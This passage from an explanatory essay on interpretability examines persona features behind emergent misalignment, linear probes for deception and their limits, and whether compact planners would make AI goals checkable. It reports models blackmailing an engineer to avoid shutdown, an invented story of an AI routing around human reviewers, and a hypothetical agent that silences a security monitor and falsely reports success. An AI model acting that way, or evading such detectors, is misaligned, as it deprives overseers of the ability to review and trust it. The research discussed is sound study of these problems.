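Experiments on open-weight models support this. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) trained four such models on harmful advice, after which up to 35% of their answers to the test questions were misaligned. Strengthening a single feature in a well-behaved version of Gemma 3 27B raised the rate to 62%, while weakening a feature in the misaligned versions of Gemma 2 9B lowered it to about 1%. Features chosen at random almost never caused misalignment. Vetter and colleagues also cite earlier work by Anna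 Soligo and colleagues and by Runjin Chen and colleagues, who found directions for misalignment or for character traits without using sparse autoencoders. Harmful training in different subjects led to similar directions.

### Directions that exist before the harmful training

If the model already has bad characters, researchers should be able to find them before any harmful training. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) did this with a 14-billion-parameter model. Nadaf ran the same answers through the model twice, once after a prompt describing the speaker as reckless and once after one describing the speaker as cautious. Because the answers were identical, the difference in activations reflected how the prompt described the speaker.

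Nadaf summarised these differences with four directions for each of four subjects. The model uses 5,120 numbers to represent each token, so two random sets of four directions would overlap by an average of

4 / 5,120 ≈ 0.08%

The sets for different subjects overlapped by 51%, so the model represents recklessness in much the same way whether the subject is code or sport.

Nadaf then tested whether emergent misalignment depends on these directions. Ordinary harmful training made 27.7% of answers misaligned. Removing the directions from the activations throughout training reduced this to zero, while removing the same number of random directions had no effect. Adding the directions to the original model, without any harmful training, made up to 45.4% of its answers misaligned.

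Four directions stored at 16 bits per number take up about 41 kilobytes, almost exactly the size of Crafty's search file. But like the steering vectors for rhymes, they turn a behavior on, and the mechanism that produces a reckless answer is elsewhere. Nadaf's three attempts to edit the finished weights illustrate the difference. After the most precise edit, about 97% of the activation pattern formed again, and making the model misaligned took no more steering than before.

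The prevention result is harder to interpret because removing the directions during training stopped the model from learning the narrow bad behaviour as well as the broad one. Since the model never learned to give bad advice, it had nothing to generalise from. The result for adding the directions avoids this problem, so it is better evidence that they influence conduct broadly. Nadaf tested only one model.

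### Several kinds of bad character

The features that researchers found to make models misbehave do not all have the same effects, which is evidence against a single direction from good to evil. When Wang and colleagues strengthened the toxic persona feature, GPT-4o recommended more crimes but made no more factual errors. Strengthening a feature for sarcasm and satire did cause factual errors. Models trained on different kinds of bad advice also misbehaved in different ways, and no single feature reproduced any model's whole pattern.

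Vetter and colleagues found similar variety. They strengthened three features in Gemma 2 9B, one at a time, and used the same prompt each time. The three outputs were a claim that the whole world would worship the model, a lecture on how men and women should behave, and a call for mass mobilisation. The feature that was best at causing misalignment in this model could not reliably be used to reverse it, perhaps because the harmful training had worked through other features.

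Researchers also found these features partly by selecting which ones to test. Vetter and colleagues picked about 30 candidates per model based on descriptions of what activated them, and only a fifth of those caused misalignment. How much a feature's activity had changed in training did not predict how well it caused misalignment. A few features can therefore have large effects without accounting for everything the training changed.

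*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) considers whether harmful training damages a model's ability to keep its characters distinct, as well as shifting it from one character to another. It proposes training a model on harmful examples while rewarding it for answering questionnaires as each character would have before the training. If the model's default character still became harmful, a shift between intact characters would be enough to explain the misalignment.

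### Training that carries over and training that does not

If a model has one character, changing it in one situation should change it in others. Emergent misalignment and its reversal both fit this expectation. Wang and colleagues trained a misaligned GPT-4o on about 120 examples of secure code, and its misalignment nearly disappeared. Training on correct health advice worked almost as well, although the model was still more likely to write insecure code.

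Developers have found it harder to spread good conduct. Kutasov and colleagues studied why Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer in a fictional test to avoid being shut down. The models' safety training had consisted almost entirely of conversations, and the researchers concluded that it did not carry over well to situations in which a model uses tools and acts alone. They tried several remedies on older Claude models:

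- **Examples of refusing similar temptations.** These reduced misconduct, averaged over three tests, only from 22% to 15%. If the examples also explained the ethical reasons for refusing, it fell to about 3%.
- **Advice to people facing ethical dilemmas.** This improved the tests as much as the best examples of refusing, with about one twenty-eighth as much text. It also gave better results in a separate, broader audit.
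- **Documents about Claude's principles and stories about good AI systems.** A large set of these cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although most of the stories had nothing to do with blackmail.

Further reinforcement learning did not undo the improvements from the documents. Training on scenarios close to the test was less reliable. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had this training, hardly ever blackmailed anyone, but in situations very different from the test it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which did not have this training.

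Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse in a test that gave it a chance to sabotage cancer research when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Even after training on documents about Claude's principles, models gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks and what they themselves think. Good conduct apparently depended partly on the model playing a character called Claude, which it did not always do.

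Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had more success with targeted training in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*. AI agents devised ways to reduce ten known problems, including deception and excessive agreement with users. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not used, in long conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. But the agents worked on one problem at a time, so the results are better evidence that a fix for deception can be robust than that such a fix improves a model's general character.

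In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (December 2026) wrote that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. He begins his team's account with practical reasons for concern, including real cyberattacks by AI systems and attempts to cover up forbidden actions.

Anthropic's *Claude’s values across models and languages* (2026) used 300,000 ordinary conversations with Claude to compress thousands of values into four scales, including one from emotional warmth to rigour. Claude's position on these scales varied with the model and the language. Four numbers are a very short description, but they summarise tendencies over many replies and do not determine what Claude will do in any one of them.

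Bad character spreads more easily, possibly because models already learn it in pre-training. Vetter and colleagues searched a million web documents for the text that most activated the harmful features and found many stories about villains and domination. Further training can make a model act like a villain by strengthening something it already has. The character that Anthropic wants for Claude is newer and more specific, so training has to build more of it.

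Exposure to stories isn't enough, however. Vetter and colleagues found that training models on the web documents themselves did not reliably make them misaligned, but training them on questions and answers that a language model had written from the same material did. To behave like a character, a model may have to learn both what the character is like and that the assistant is that character. The stories that helped Claude were also written by a language model, and Kutasov and colleagues followed them with training on conversations, which may be why the stories worked.

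### A goal as a pointer

These results suggest how a goal could be compact without being easy to understand. A model might store only a pointer, an internal state that picks out a concept the model has already learned.

A pointer can be very short. Choosing one of the 2.1 million features that Wang and colleagues used takes

log₂(2,100,000) ≈ 21 bits

But those 21 bits are useful only to someone who has the model and its list of features. A full description also has to include the concept:

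description of the goal = pointer + what the concept covers

For some goals, the second part, the concept the goal points to, is short too. "The shortest route" can be defined in a sentence. The word "rabbit" in Claude's poem is nearly as simple, because anyone can check whether the line ends with it. But a model learns concepts such as "what a villain would do" or "what is good for this patient" from a huge number of stories, arguments and individual cases, so they are part of its long-tailed knowledge.

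Suppose researchers find a medical AI assistant's goal, and it points to the patient's health. They still would not know whether the assistant would lie to a frightened patient to get them to take a medicine. That depends on whether the model's concept of health includes trust and the patient's right to refuse, and on how much these count relative to survival. Two models with the same pointer could act differently because they had learned different things about medicine.

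One of the models in Sheshadri and colleagues' audits cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that produced the expected test results. The sparse autoencoder showed the auditing agent directly relevant features, for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. The agent had therefore found the subject of the behaviour, but it still asked general questions about puzzles and code and did not discover the cheating.

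A model's behavior can be just as misleading about its goal. Nanda describes an experiment in which models resisted being shut down while they were solving math problems. His colleague Senthooran Rajamanoharan read their reasoning and found that they were trying to finish the problems, although the resistance had looked like self-preservation. They stopped resisting once they were told in the prompt that another AI would finish the work, whereas someone who thought their goal was survival would have expected them to keep resisting.

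A pointer may also be hard to replace cleanly. Nanda compares some attempts to edit a model's facts to adding ten new records to a database without deleting the old one. The model's output then places the Eiffel Tower in Rome, but the record for Paris is still there. Strengthening a good character could likewise leave a bad one in place for other inputs to activate.

Nobody has yet shown that a language model's planning takes its goal from a persona feature. Most experiments on these features used short answers to questions, which did not require the model to pursue a goal over many steps. A character could influence conduct through thousands of separate habits, without any planner using it as a goal. If planning does use a persona feature as a pointer to its goal, researchers could learn more about that goal by strengthening the feature and watching the model in many situations, as Wang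 and colleagues did. But this would still be behavioural testing, so it would reveal only what the model does in the situations researchers try.

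## Deception: one detectable signal or many behaviours

Behavioural tests are least reliable against deception, because a model that deceives well can give the same answers as an honest one. An internal sign of deception would therefore be especially useful. If all deception shared one such sign, researchers could detect deception without knowing the model's goal or what it was hiding.

### What counts as deception

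*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) defines strategic deception as systematically trying to give someone a false belief to achieve something. A model that gives the wrong date for a battle because it learned the wrong date is only making an error. A model that plays a murderer denying his crime in a story writes something false, but it isn't trying to mislead the user who asked for the story.

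Smith and colleagues also distinguish strategic deception from simpler kinds found in animals. A stick insect fools predators by its shape alone. An opossum plays dead by instinct when it feels threatened. A poker player's bluff is strategic because it depends on what the opponent will believe, and the player would play differently against someone who could see through it. A model trained to answer wrongly whenever the user is called Alice is probably more like the opossum.

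Many researchers instead study lying, which they define as asserting something the model believes to be false. Lying is easier to test for because researchers don't need evidence of a plan, but they still need evidence of what the model believes.

### The case for one signal

To mislead someone deliberately, a model has to represent what is true and also aim to make the person believe something else. It might represent both in the same way whether it is lying about whales or bank accounts, since one general method has a shorter description than a separate method for every topic. A linear probe could then detect deception on any topic by calculating

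score = w · h + b

where h is the model's activations, w is a direction the probe has learned and b is a constant. The probe flags an answer if its score is above some threshold.

In 2024, Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained "sleeper agents", models that misbehave only when a trigger phrase is present. Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues, also at Anthropic, then reported that simple probes could detect them. But Smith and colleagues question whether such a model is deceiving strategically or just carrying out a conditioned reflex. If it is a reflex, the probes might not detect a deliberate plan.

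Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues looked for something more general in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025). Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, describe the method:

1. Take simple factual statements and present each one as the model's own reply.
2. Put an instruction before it, telling the model to pretend to be either an honest or a deceptive person.
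3. Cut off the end of the statement, so that the probe sees "The blue whale is the" but not whether the claim turns out to be true.
4. Train the probe to tell from the activations which instruction the model received.

The words of the reply are the same in both cases, so the probe has to use the instruction's effect on the model's internal state. The researchers then tested the probe on quite different behaviour, such as concealing insider trading and deliberately doing badly on safety tests. Its AUROC was above 0.96, meaning that a randomly chosen deceptive answer would score higher than a randomly chosen honest one more than 96% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

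The probe also seemed to catch at least 96% of deceptive answers while flagging only 1% of ordinary ones. But Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, found that the released code did not set the threshold as the original paper described. Correcting this lowered the share caught on a role-playing test from 96% to 73.2%. The mistake would not have affected the AUROC, which doesn't depend on a threshold.

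*Rift* (2026) also supports the idea of one signal. A probe trained on lies only in English perfectly separated lies from honest answers in Russian, Chinese, Spanish and German. Probes also transferred between role-played lies and a bluffing game. However, the researchers had asked for all of these lies, so they may have more in common than lies in general.

### How much different lies have in common

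Natarajan and colleagues tried the standard honest and deceptive instructions on a smaller model, Gemma 2 9B, with ten sets of test questions. The probe's AUROC was 0.984 on a game in which the model had to lie, but only 0.374 on questions that pressured it to deny known facts, where honest answers usually scored as more deceptive than lies.

One example suggests why. The model had to play a Boeing spokesperson and protect the company's reputation. When an airline executive asked about software problems in the 737 MAX, the model answered truthfully, and the probe flagged the answer as deceptive. Natarajan and colleagues suspect that the probe flags truthful answers when the role calls for a lie.

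They then trained probes with instructions for 16 specific kinds of deception, including bluffing, concealment and forgery. Picking the best of these probes for each set of questions raised the average AUROC from 0.689 to 0.797. This is an upper limit, because they chose the probes after seeing the results. The probes' scores fell into four groups, so the probes were not detecting 16 unrelated signals. In the most closely related group, six probes, including those for white lies, exaggeration and forgery, had an average correlation of 0.85.

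The directions for spontaneous and requested lies also partly overlap. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (Luikham, 2026) compared the two in Llama 3.1 70B. The directions for inventing false information had a cosine similarity of 0.52, where 1 means identical and two random directions would score about 0.01. Only about a quarter of one direction's squared length (0.52² ≈ 0.27) therefore lies along the other. Even so, a probe trained on spontaneous deception classified requested deception with 98% accuracy, and probes trained on requested deception classified spontaneous deception with at most 89% accuracy.

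Boxo, Yoo and colleagues seem to find much more variety in *Caught in the Act* (2025). They repeatedly looked for a direction that encodes deception, removed it and looked for another, and found between 20 and nearly 100 directions, depending on the model. A single internal state can leave traces in many directions, so this doesn't mean that there are 100 kinds of deception.

Probes may also respond to the wording of a lie. In *The Geometry of Lies*, Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026) studied cases in which Llama 3.3 70B denied knowing an answer. A direction they built from role-played characters, much like the persona directions in the previous section, flagged 88% of the lies, but also 95% of the honest denials. When they compared only replies that used exactly the same sentence, such directions did no better than the best random ones.

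Al Zami and colleagues then looked for the model's knowledge in its activations. They compared 60 questions it could answer with 60 that nobody could, making it deny knowing the answers to both sets in the same words. The resulting direction separated the lies from the honest denials with an AUROC of 0.79. The method also worked on Mistral, narrowly on Qwen, and not on Gemma, for which they had only 34 lies. In some models, then, researchers can detect that a model knows an answer it denies knowing. A deceiver must also represent the aim of misleading, which may need a separate detector.

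### Lies that training put there

Most of these tests use models that lie because of a prompt. Safety researchers worry more about a model that learned to lie in training, so Cooney and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute trained 13 models to keep secrets. One treats the user as a woman but denies knowing the user's gender. When the user asks it to translate "I went" into French, it writes the feminine form, "je suis allée".

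They tested three detectors that do not read the model's reasoning. One is the Goldowsky-Dill probe. Another is a probe on the model's answer to the question of whether it has just lied. The third uses the probabilities of yes and no on 50 unrelated questions that the researchers ask afterwards. The table gives balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed, so guessing scores 0.5:

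| Detector | Lies caused by a prompt | Lies learned in training |
|---|---|---|
| Goldowsky-Dill probe | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Probe on "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |

Both probes still picked up some of the signal, each with an AUROC of 0.75, so part of the problem was that a threshold set on ordinary answers no longer suited these models.

To find out whether the training or the type of secret caused the drop, Cooney and colleagues prompted an ordinary model to keep the secret about gender. The Goldowsky-Dill probe still did no better than guessing, so it probably doesn't detect this kind of lie at all. The "did you lie?" probe scored 0.85, so the training seems to have weakened the signal for that probe.

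An AI judge that read the models' written reasoning scored 0.82 on the trained lies. That comparison favours the judge, because the researchers kept only examples in which the reasoning revealed the hidden belief.

The signal doesn't seem to be harder to detect in larger and more capable models, at least when a prompt causes the lie. Across 31 open-weight models with 2 billion to a trillion parameters, all the detectors tended to work better on more capable models.

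### Deception without a deceptive part

In *Charbel-Raphaël and Lucius discuss Interpretability*, Bushnaq said he did not expect to find a "lying component". He expected a model to have skills for predicting and dealing with people, which it could use to lie if that suited its aims. Segerie thought deception might be very diffuse, with no particular part of the model responsible. He added that a system could be deceptive without any clear goal of deceiving people.

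Nate Soares (2023), in *Deep Deceptiveness*, shows how this could happen in an invented story:

1. An AI designs biology experiments and sends them to a laboratory run by people. Its developers have trained it against deception, and it has learned to shut down any line of thought that it recognises as leading there.
2. While preparing an unusually long set of instructions, it checks the plan for problems. Long instructions have caused long delays before, and it estimates a chance of more than 1% that these will block the laboratory for 200 years.
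3. The real cause of the delays is that people review the instructions. The AI can't consider this, because it shuts down thoughts about human review. It can still study the delays, and it finds that they depend on how novel the instructions are and on what the operators have been asking that day. Then this line of thought keeps stopping too.
4. A monitoring process treats the stops as a fault. It uses a method that has worked on other problems and translates the situation into an abstract network. Some points in the network stand for the operators, and numbers on the connections represent how carefully they check.
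5. A general search finds a solution, which is to send about a dozen much smaller requests first and wait for a particular weekday to send the long one.

The AI has found a way past its reviewers using only methods that are also useful for honest work. Its block on deception did not apply to the abstract network, and extending the block might damage its ability to play strategy games or plan routes. Soares argues that the problem stems from a fact about the world, that deceiving the operators helps the AI achieve its aims. A general problem-solver tends to find and exploit such facts. Developers could try to change the situation so that deception would not help, or make sure that the AI never combines its abilities in this way. Soares thinks the second option requires a far deeper understanding of the AI than developers expect to need.

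Soares calls the story fanciful and unlikely, so it is evidence only of what is possible. It also depends on convenient details. The AI remembers the delays but has no memory of people rejecting its instructions, which is why it fears a 200-year blockage. Mark Xu, another alignment researcher, asked why the AI would resort to an abstract network rather than something more mundane, and Soares agreed that the question was fair.

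The story shows that blocking recognisably deceptive thoughts may not prevent deceptive results. The plan might still be detectable, because the network records how carefully each operator checks, and a researcher who could read that record would have good reason to worry.

The AI also isn't clearly engaged in strategic deception as Smith and colleagues define it, because its aim is to avoid a delay, not to give the operators a false belief. A perfect detector of deceptive intent could fail to flag the AI even as the operators lost their chance to review the instructions. The story is therefore only weak evidence against a common signal for deliberate deception, but it is a strong reason not to rely on that signal to catch everything dangerous.

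Much simpler systems have misled people without any intent. *Thoughts On (Solving) Deep Deception* describes simulated organisms that the computer scientist Charles Ofria studied in 2000. To stop replication from speeding up, he tested every mutant in a separate environment and deleted those that replicated faster than their parents. Eventually, organisms evolved that paused their replication during the test and resumed it afterwards. Like the opossum, they did not need to represent what anyone believed.

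### Lies that nobody can verify

All the scores above are meaningful only if researchers know which answers are deceptive. Smith and colleagues argue that nobody yet has the reliable examples of strategic deception needed to test a detector.

Role-play can make it hard to tell whether a model is being deceptive. One test in a widely used honesty benchmark casts the model as a secret service agent who has to hide a security breach from the president. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro assured the president that all was well, but also described its rigid posture and steady voice, as if it were writing a novel. The benchmark would count this as dishonest. When Smith and colleagues asked Gemini who would write such prompts, it often guessed an AI safety researcher. The insider-trading test, on which the Goldowsky-Dill probe did well, also has the model play a character.

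A prompt may also change what a model believes. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a Chinese model, they found it very difficult to make Gemini admit that it wasn't. They think Gemini may have come to believe it was Qwen, in which case its false answers were honest.

Cooney and colleagues found plainer mistakes in a set of supposed lies made up of wrong answers to questions about hazardous subjects. When they had another AI model check the answer key, it disagreed on 34% of the supposed lies and 13% of the honest answers. If 34 out of 100 supposed lies were really honest, a perfect detector would flag only the other 66 and appear to miss about a third of the lies, while a detector that responded to something irrelevant in all 100 would appear to catch every lie.

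Asking the model doesn't settle the matter either. The 56 models with hidden behaviours in the previous section were based on Llama 3.3 70B. That model gave answers admitting to four such behaviours on 17.5% to 20% of the relevant questions before anyone had trained it to show them.

Testing lie detectors on AI models is partly circular, because proving that a model is lying requires finding out what it really believes, which is itself a kind of lie detection. Test sets are therefore likely to leave out the lies that are hardest to expose. Researchers who build software to detect human lies have a similar problem. *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection* (2026) reports that researchers had to infer who was lying in about a quarter of studies, and estimates that unverifiable labels may inflate accuracy by 5.7 percentage points.

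### When deception is rare

Even with perfect labels, a detector that looks accurate in a test can produce mostly false alarms in use. Suppose it catches 73% of deceptive answers and wrongly flags 1% of honest ones. If one answer in 1,000 is deceptive, a million answers include 1,000 deceptive and 999,000 honest ones. The detector flags 730 of the deceptive answers and 9,990 of the honest ones, so the share of its alarms that are correct is

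730 / (730 + 9,990) ≈ 6.8%

If one answer in ten were deceptive, about 89% of the same detector's flags would be correct. At a rate of one in 1,000, the detector could wrongly flag only about 0.07% of honest answers if half its flags were to be correct.

Real detectors may do worse. When Al Zami and colleagues set thresholds that flagged 1% of the honest answers in each test, none of their six detectors caught more than 47% of the lies on any model. Researchers also often set the threshold using ordinary requests, so a detector that reacts to fiction would raise more false alarms when people use a model to write stories.

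When only 6.8% of a detector's alarms are correct, a single alarm is far too little evidence to conclude that a model is lying. The detector is still useful as a first filter, because it reduces a million answers to fewer than 11,000, which a slower and more expensive method could then check. In his interview with Wiblin, Nanda argues that moderately reliable detection of deception would be very valuable, even though no method can guarantee that a model is honest.

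### Detecting deception and removing it

A signature of deception is an internal pattern that reliably accompanies deception, while a mechanism is whatever produces the deception. Smith and colleagues compare the signature to stress in human liars. Stress can help an interrogator detect lies, but people can lie without feeling stressed, and a drug that kept a liar calm would not make them honest.

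A signature can be compact. For Llama 3.3 70B, a probe's direction is 8,192 numbers, or about 16 kilobytes at 16 bits each. The mechanism that produces deception could be much larger, or have no parts that serve only deception. Smith and colleagues describe a chess program that often plays discovered attacks, in which one piece moves out of the way so that another can attack. The program may have no component for discovered attacks, because its general search finds each one separately. Crafty's search routine is compact and could find such moves, but a programmer could not remove that ability without damaging the rest of its play.

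Luikham's experiments come closest to testing a mechanism. Adding to Llama's activations a direction for inventing false information raised the model's average score for such invention from 6 to 85 out of 100. In the few cases where the model had invented something spontaneously, subtracting the direction made about 97% of the answers honest. Random directions made 35% honest, so part of the effect may come from disturbing the activations by that amount in any direction.

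The directions that best changed the model's behaviour came from the end of the prompt, before the model began to answer. A probe for spontaneous deception was right only 53% of the time at that point, little better than guessing, so the activations that best reveal deception are not the best ones for controlling it. These directions do not contain the ability they trigger, and the same is true of the vectors that change a rhyme.

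If Bushnaq is right, much of the ability to deceive is ordinary social skill. To deceive a patient, a medical assistant has to work out what the patient believes and which explanation they will accept. It needs the same understanding to correct a patient's mistake, so removing that understanding would also make the assistant worse at telling the truth. Bushnaq hoped instead to learn how models represent their goals, and to give them goals that match people's.

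## What a compact planner would give safety research

Suppose researchers discovered, as Bushnaq hoped, that a large language model plans with a short search procedure that takes its goal from a separate representation. They would still have to find this planner in each new model, change its goal where necessary, and show that the model contains no second planner and no harmful rule. The planner's compactness would help a lot with the first two tasks but much less with the third.

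### Finding the planner and changing its goal

One convincing example is enough to show that a model has a planner. Researchers could test a candidate planner by using it to explain a failure and then repairing that failure, as Taufeeque and colleagues did with the Sokoban network. Developers could then read the model's plans before it carried them out. If an agent planned to switch off a monitoring program before starting a task, the plan would include that step even if the agent left it out of its written reasoning.

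To change the goal, developers would have to choose a new one, and if the goal is only a pointer to a concept, they would also have to know what that concept covers. But they could check their edit by giving the model varied tasks and reading the plans it made. If the edit had given the planner the wrong goal, at least some of those plans would probably look wrong.

If a model plans with a bag of heuristics, there might be no single plan for researchers to read. To change its goal, developers would have to edit thousands of rules or retrain the model, and retraining can leave part of the old goal in place.

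### Showing that nothing else is there

A claim that a network has no mechanism for deception covers every part of the network, including the parts nobody has explained. In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025), Neel Nanda asks how researchers could know they hadn't missed such a mechanism, and whether they would need to understand 90%, 99% or 99.99% of the model. Wiblin raised the same worry when he interviewed Nanda, suggesting that deception could be in the last 1%.

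Consider an invented network with a million components. Researchers have explained 950,000 of them, or 95%, and among these they have found a compact planner with a harmless goal. Suppose they pick 1,000 of the other 50,000 at random, study them closely and find nothing harmful. At the usual 95% confidence level, up to 0.3% of the remainder could still be harmful, because

(1 − 0.003)^1,000 ≈ 0.05

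and 0.3% of 50,000 is 150 components.

The smaller a planner can be, the less reassuring it is to have explained a high percentage of a network. If 95% of a network with 100 billion parameters has been explained, the other 5% still contains 5 billion parameters. The Sokoban network plans with about half a million, so the unexplained part could hold about 10,000 planners of that size.

The unexplained remainder also contains the long tail. Researchers tend to explain common behaviour first because they have more examples of it, which leaves the rarely used components. Most of these probably store obscure facts, and a rule that activates only on a trigger phrase would look much like one of those facts.

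Crafty's endgame tables contain only results, so a programmer can be sure, without reading any of their 424 trillion entries, that they hold no second planner. If a network stored its facts in a similarly fixed format, researchers could rule out a hidden planner there without reading the facts. They still could not rule out harmful entries this way, since one false result could make Crafty lose or draw a game it should have won. In a real network, the same weights may hold both facts and rules, so researchers would first have to show that everything outside the planner was only data.

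A commenter on Nanda's post proposed running only the part of a model that researchers understand. This is attractive if planning is compact, because the model might lose many rare facts but still be able to plan, and it could look the facts up. Another commenter replied that existing explanations account for at most 20% to 50% of the tiny parts of models they address. Nanda added that an explanation can include behaviour that nobody has understood, for example through the exact values of a feature's activity.

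When researchers switch off one part of a network, other parts can take over, which is known as self-repair. Partly for this reason, a commenter on *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* became less optimistic about informal arguments that something is absent from a network. For example, a backup planner might do nothing until someone disabled the main one.

AI systems could greatly reduce the work of checking components. Nanda says he cannot predict what large numbers of AI systems working as researchers might achieve, but mentions that they could inspect every feature in detail. Checking every component individually could still miss harm that several components cause together.

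### Harm without a planner

An AI agent that maintains a company's servers might learn to restart programs that slow down a job, silence repeated warnings, skip tests unrelated to the job, and report success when the remaining tests pass. Suppose the company's security monitor slows down a job and sends repeated warnings. The agent restarts the monitor, which fails to start properly. The agent then silences the warnings, skips the test that would have revealed the problem, and reports success. The company has lost its security monitoring, although no part of the agent aimed at that.

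Each rule is useful on its own, and a researcher who looked for a planner would correctly report finding none. Soares's imagined AI also got past its reviewers without intending to deceive them, but it had a general search that found a way past them, whereas here the harm comes from four rules that happen to work together.

Checking the rules one at a time would not reveal this. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), by a researcher at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), similarly argues that no single neuron can be deceptive, so studying neurons separately would miss deception that comes from their interaction. The essay concludes that an explanation should divide a network into pieces that are simple and cannot combine to produce a bad outcome. Checking combinations directly is a lot of work, since 50,000 components form about 1.25 billion pairs, and checking pairs would still miss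 a problem like the servers', which took four rules.

Real incidents don't show what caused them either. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* reported that leading models from several developers had sabotaged code, assisted fraud and falsified labels used to monitor AI. A planner or a set of habits could produce any of these behaviors. Habits should usually be easier to contain, because they don't involve searching for another route when a safeguard blocks the first, but a test for planners would not detect them.

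### Understanding the whole network

Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, wants to understand networks completely. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, he compares studying a model's behaviour to debugging a program by printing messages, which each give the programmer only a little information, whereas a debugger can show at once that several assumptions were wrong. He also argues that developers who know why a safety method works can better judge whether it will work on the next kind of model.

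Gao thinks progress is measurable. The 2022 account of how GPT-2 chooses between "John" and "Mary" needed more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels. His team has since explained behaviours of similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons, though in new models trained to have few connections rather than in existing ones. The behaviour survived when they replaced the activity of everything outside such a circuit with its average on ordinary text. Gao acknowledges that every method still scores zero on the strictest measures available.

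ARC's *AlgZoo* (2026) shows how far away full understanding is. ARC's test adds up the bits of information in every check that an explanation relies on, plus whatever remains surprising about the network's accuracy. Researchers fully understand the network if the total is no larger than the number of bits that training used to select it. A network with 10 parameters that compares two numbers passes:

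- the signs and rough sizes of its parameters take 14 bits
- four comparisons between derived quantities take 4 bits
- two near-equalities, each accurate to one part in 2¹¹, take 22 bits

Even if a short algorithm for planning exists and people know it, the version that training finds could remain mostly unexplained. This has happened with a network of 432 parameters that finds the position of the second-largest of ten numbers and is right 95.3% of the time. Researchers at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) could build a network by hand that does the task with 99% accuracy, but they have explained only part of the trained one. They worked out what 5 of its 16 neurons do, such as keeping track of the largest number so far. Most of the other 11 have too many connections for the same approach. The trained network that ARC more or less understands has only 32 parameters.

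Gao's programme aims to explain everything, so it doesn't need planning to be compact. But a compact planner would give it a useful result long before it was complete. If planning were a bag of heuristics, the programme wouldn't produce that early result, and one person probably couldn't follow the finished explanation.

### Partial tools

Nanda used to share this ambition. His profile on the website of MATS, a research training programme, says he has been more pessimistic about it since mid-2024. He wrote his 2025 post partly in response to *The Urgency of Interpretability* by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and to the common argument that interpretability is a realistic path to highly reliable safeguards. Nanda suggests "highly reliable" might mean a 99.9% chance of preventing a catastrophe. He doubts that either interpretability or behavioural testing will achieve that for superintelligent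 systems without a breakthrough, and recommends combining many imperfect methods.

Combining methods works best if they fail in different cases. If two detectors each miss 10% of dangerous actions and their failures are unrelated, only 1% of those actions get past both, but if they always miss the same actions, the second detector adds nothing. A tool that reads activations can therefore be a valuable addition to one that reads text, even if it is no more accurate.

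In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), Nanda's team at Google DeepMind recommends judging methods by whether they succeed at concrete tasks related to safety. Its main example is an audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model showed no misconduct in Anthropic's existing tests, but it had become better at recognising tests. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction for this awareness from its activations, it misbehaved about 8% of the time. They did this without a full explanation of how the model recognises tests, and directions from sparse autoencoders worked no better than simpler ones.

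Anthropic's interpretability team has since made a similar shift. Lindsey wrote in December 2026 that the team had mainly aimed to understand networks fully, but now concentrates on work likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that models are getting better at solving problems without writing down their reasoning. This makes Nanda's approach more urgent, but it also weakens one of its best tools, reading the written reasoning, which he considered in 2025 to be an easier first step than interpretability.

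The pragmatic programme does not depend on compact planning either. Developers never expected a guarantee from it, and they can use a detector without knowing the mechanism, because a detector needs only a signature. A compact planner would give them one more thing to monitor. If planning were a bag of heuristics, they would not have that, and a detector trained on some situations might be less likely to work in others where different heuristics are active.

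### Doubts about the returns

Segerie's *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (2023) argues that people who want to achieve something with interpretability could probably achieve it better by other means. He thinks this is particularly true of deceptive alignment, in which a model only pretends to share its developers' aims. The audits by Sheshadri and colleagues support him, since the best tools used only the models' output. The audit of Sonnet 4.5 counts against him, because the behavioural tests had stopped working and an internal edit partly repaired them.

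Stanford's *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* replies to a related criticism with examples of interpretability improving AI. For instance, the discovery of attention heads that continue repeated patterns led to better designs for another type of language model. But most of these examples improved what AI can do, so they don't show whether interpretability can catch a deceptive model.

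Another sceptical argument, from the study of complex systems, is that even a complete description of an AI system's planner might not allow researchers to predict its actions. The quickest way to find out what an ecosystem will do may be to let it run, because no simpler calculation gives the same answer, and the same may be true of an AI system in a complicated environment. The search routine of the chess program Crafty, for example, is short and readable, but the practical way to find out which move it will choose is to run it.

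Safety rarely requires such exact predictions, though. Anyone who reads Crafty's code can tell that it considers only moves from its list of legal moves, whatever the position. Researchers might likewise prove, without predicting any particular plan, that a planner never considers a certain kind of action.

These doubts are weakest if planning is compact, because a small planner would take less work to study and might have simple limits like Crafty's. They are much stronger if planning is a bag of heuristics, since researchers would have to study many rules and predict how they combine. Proving absence would still be a problem in either case.

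### Interpreting knowledge before planning

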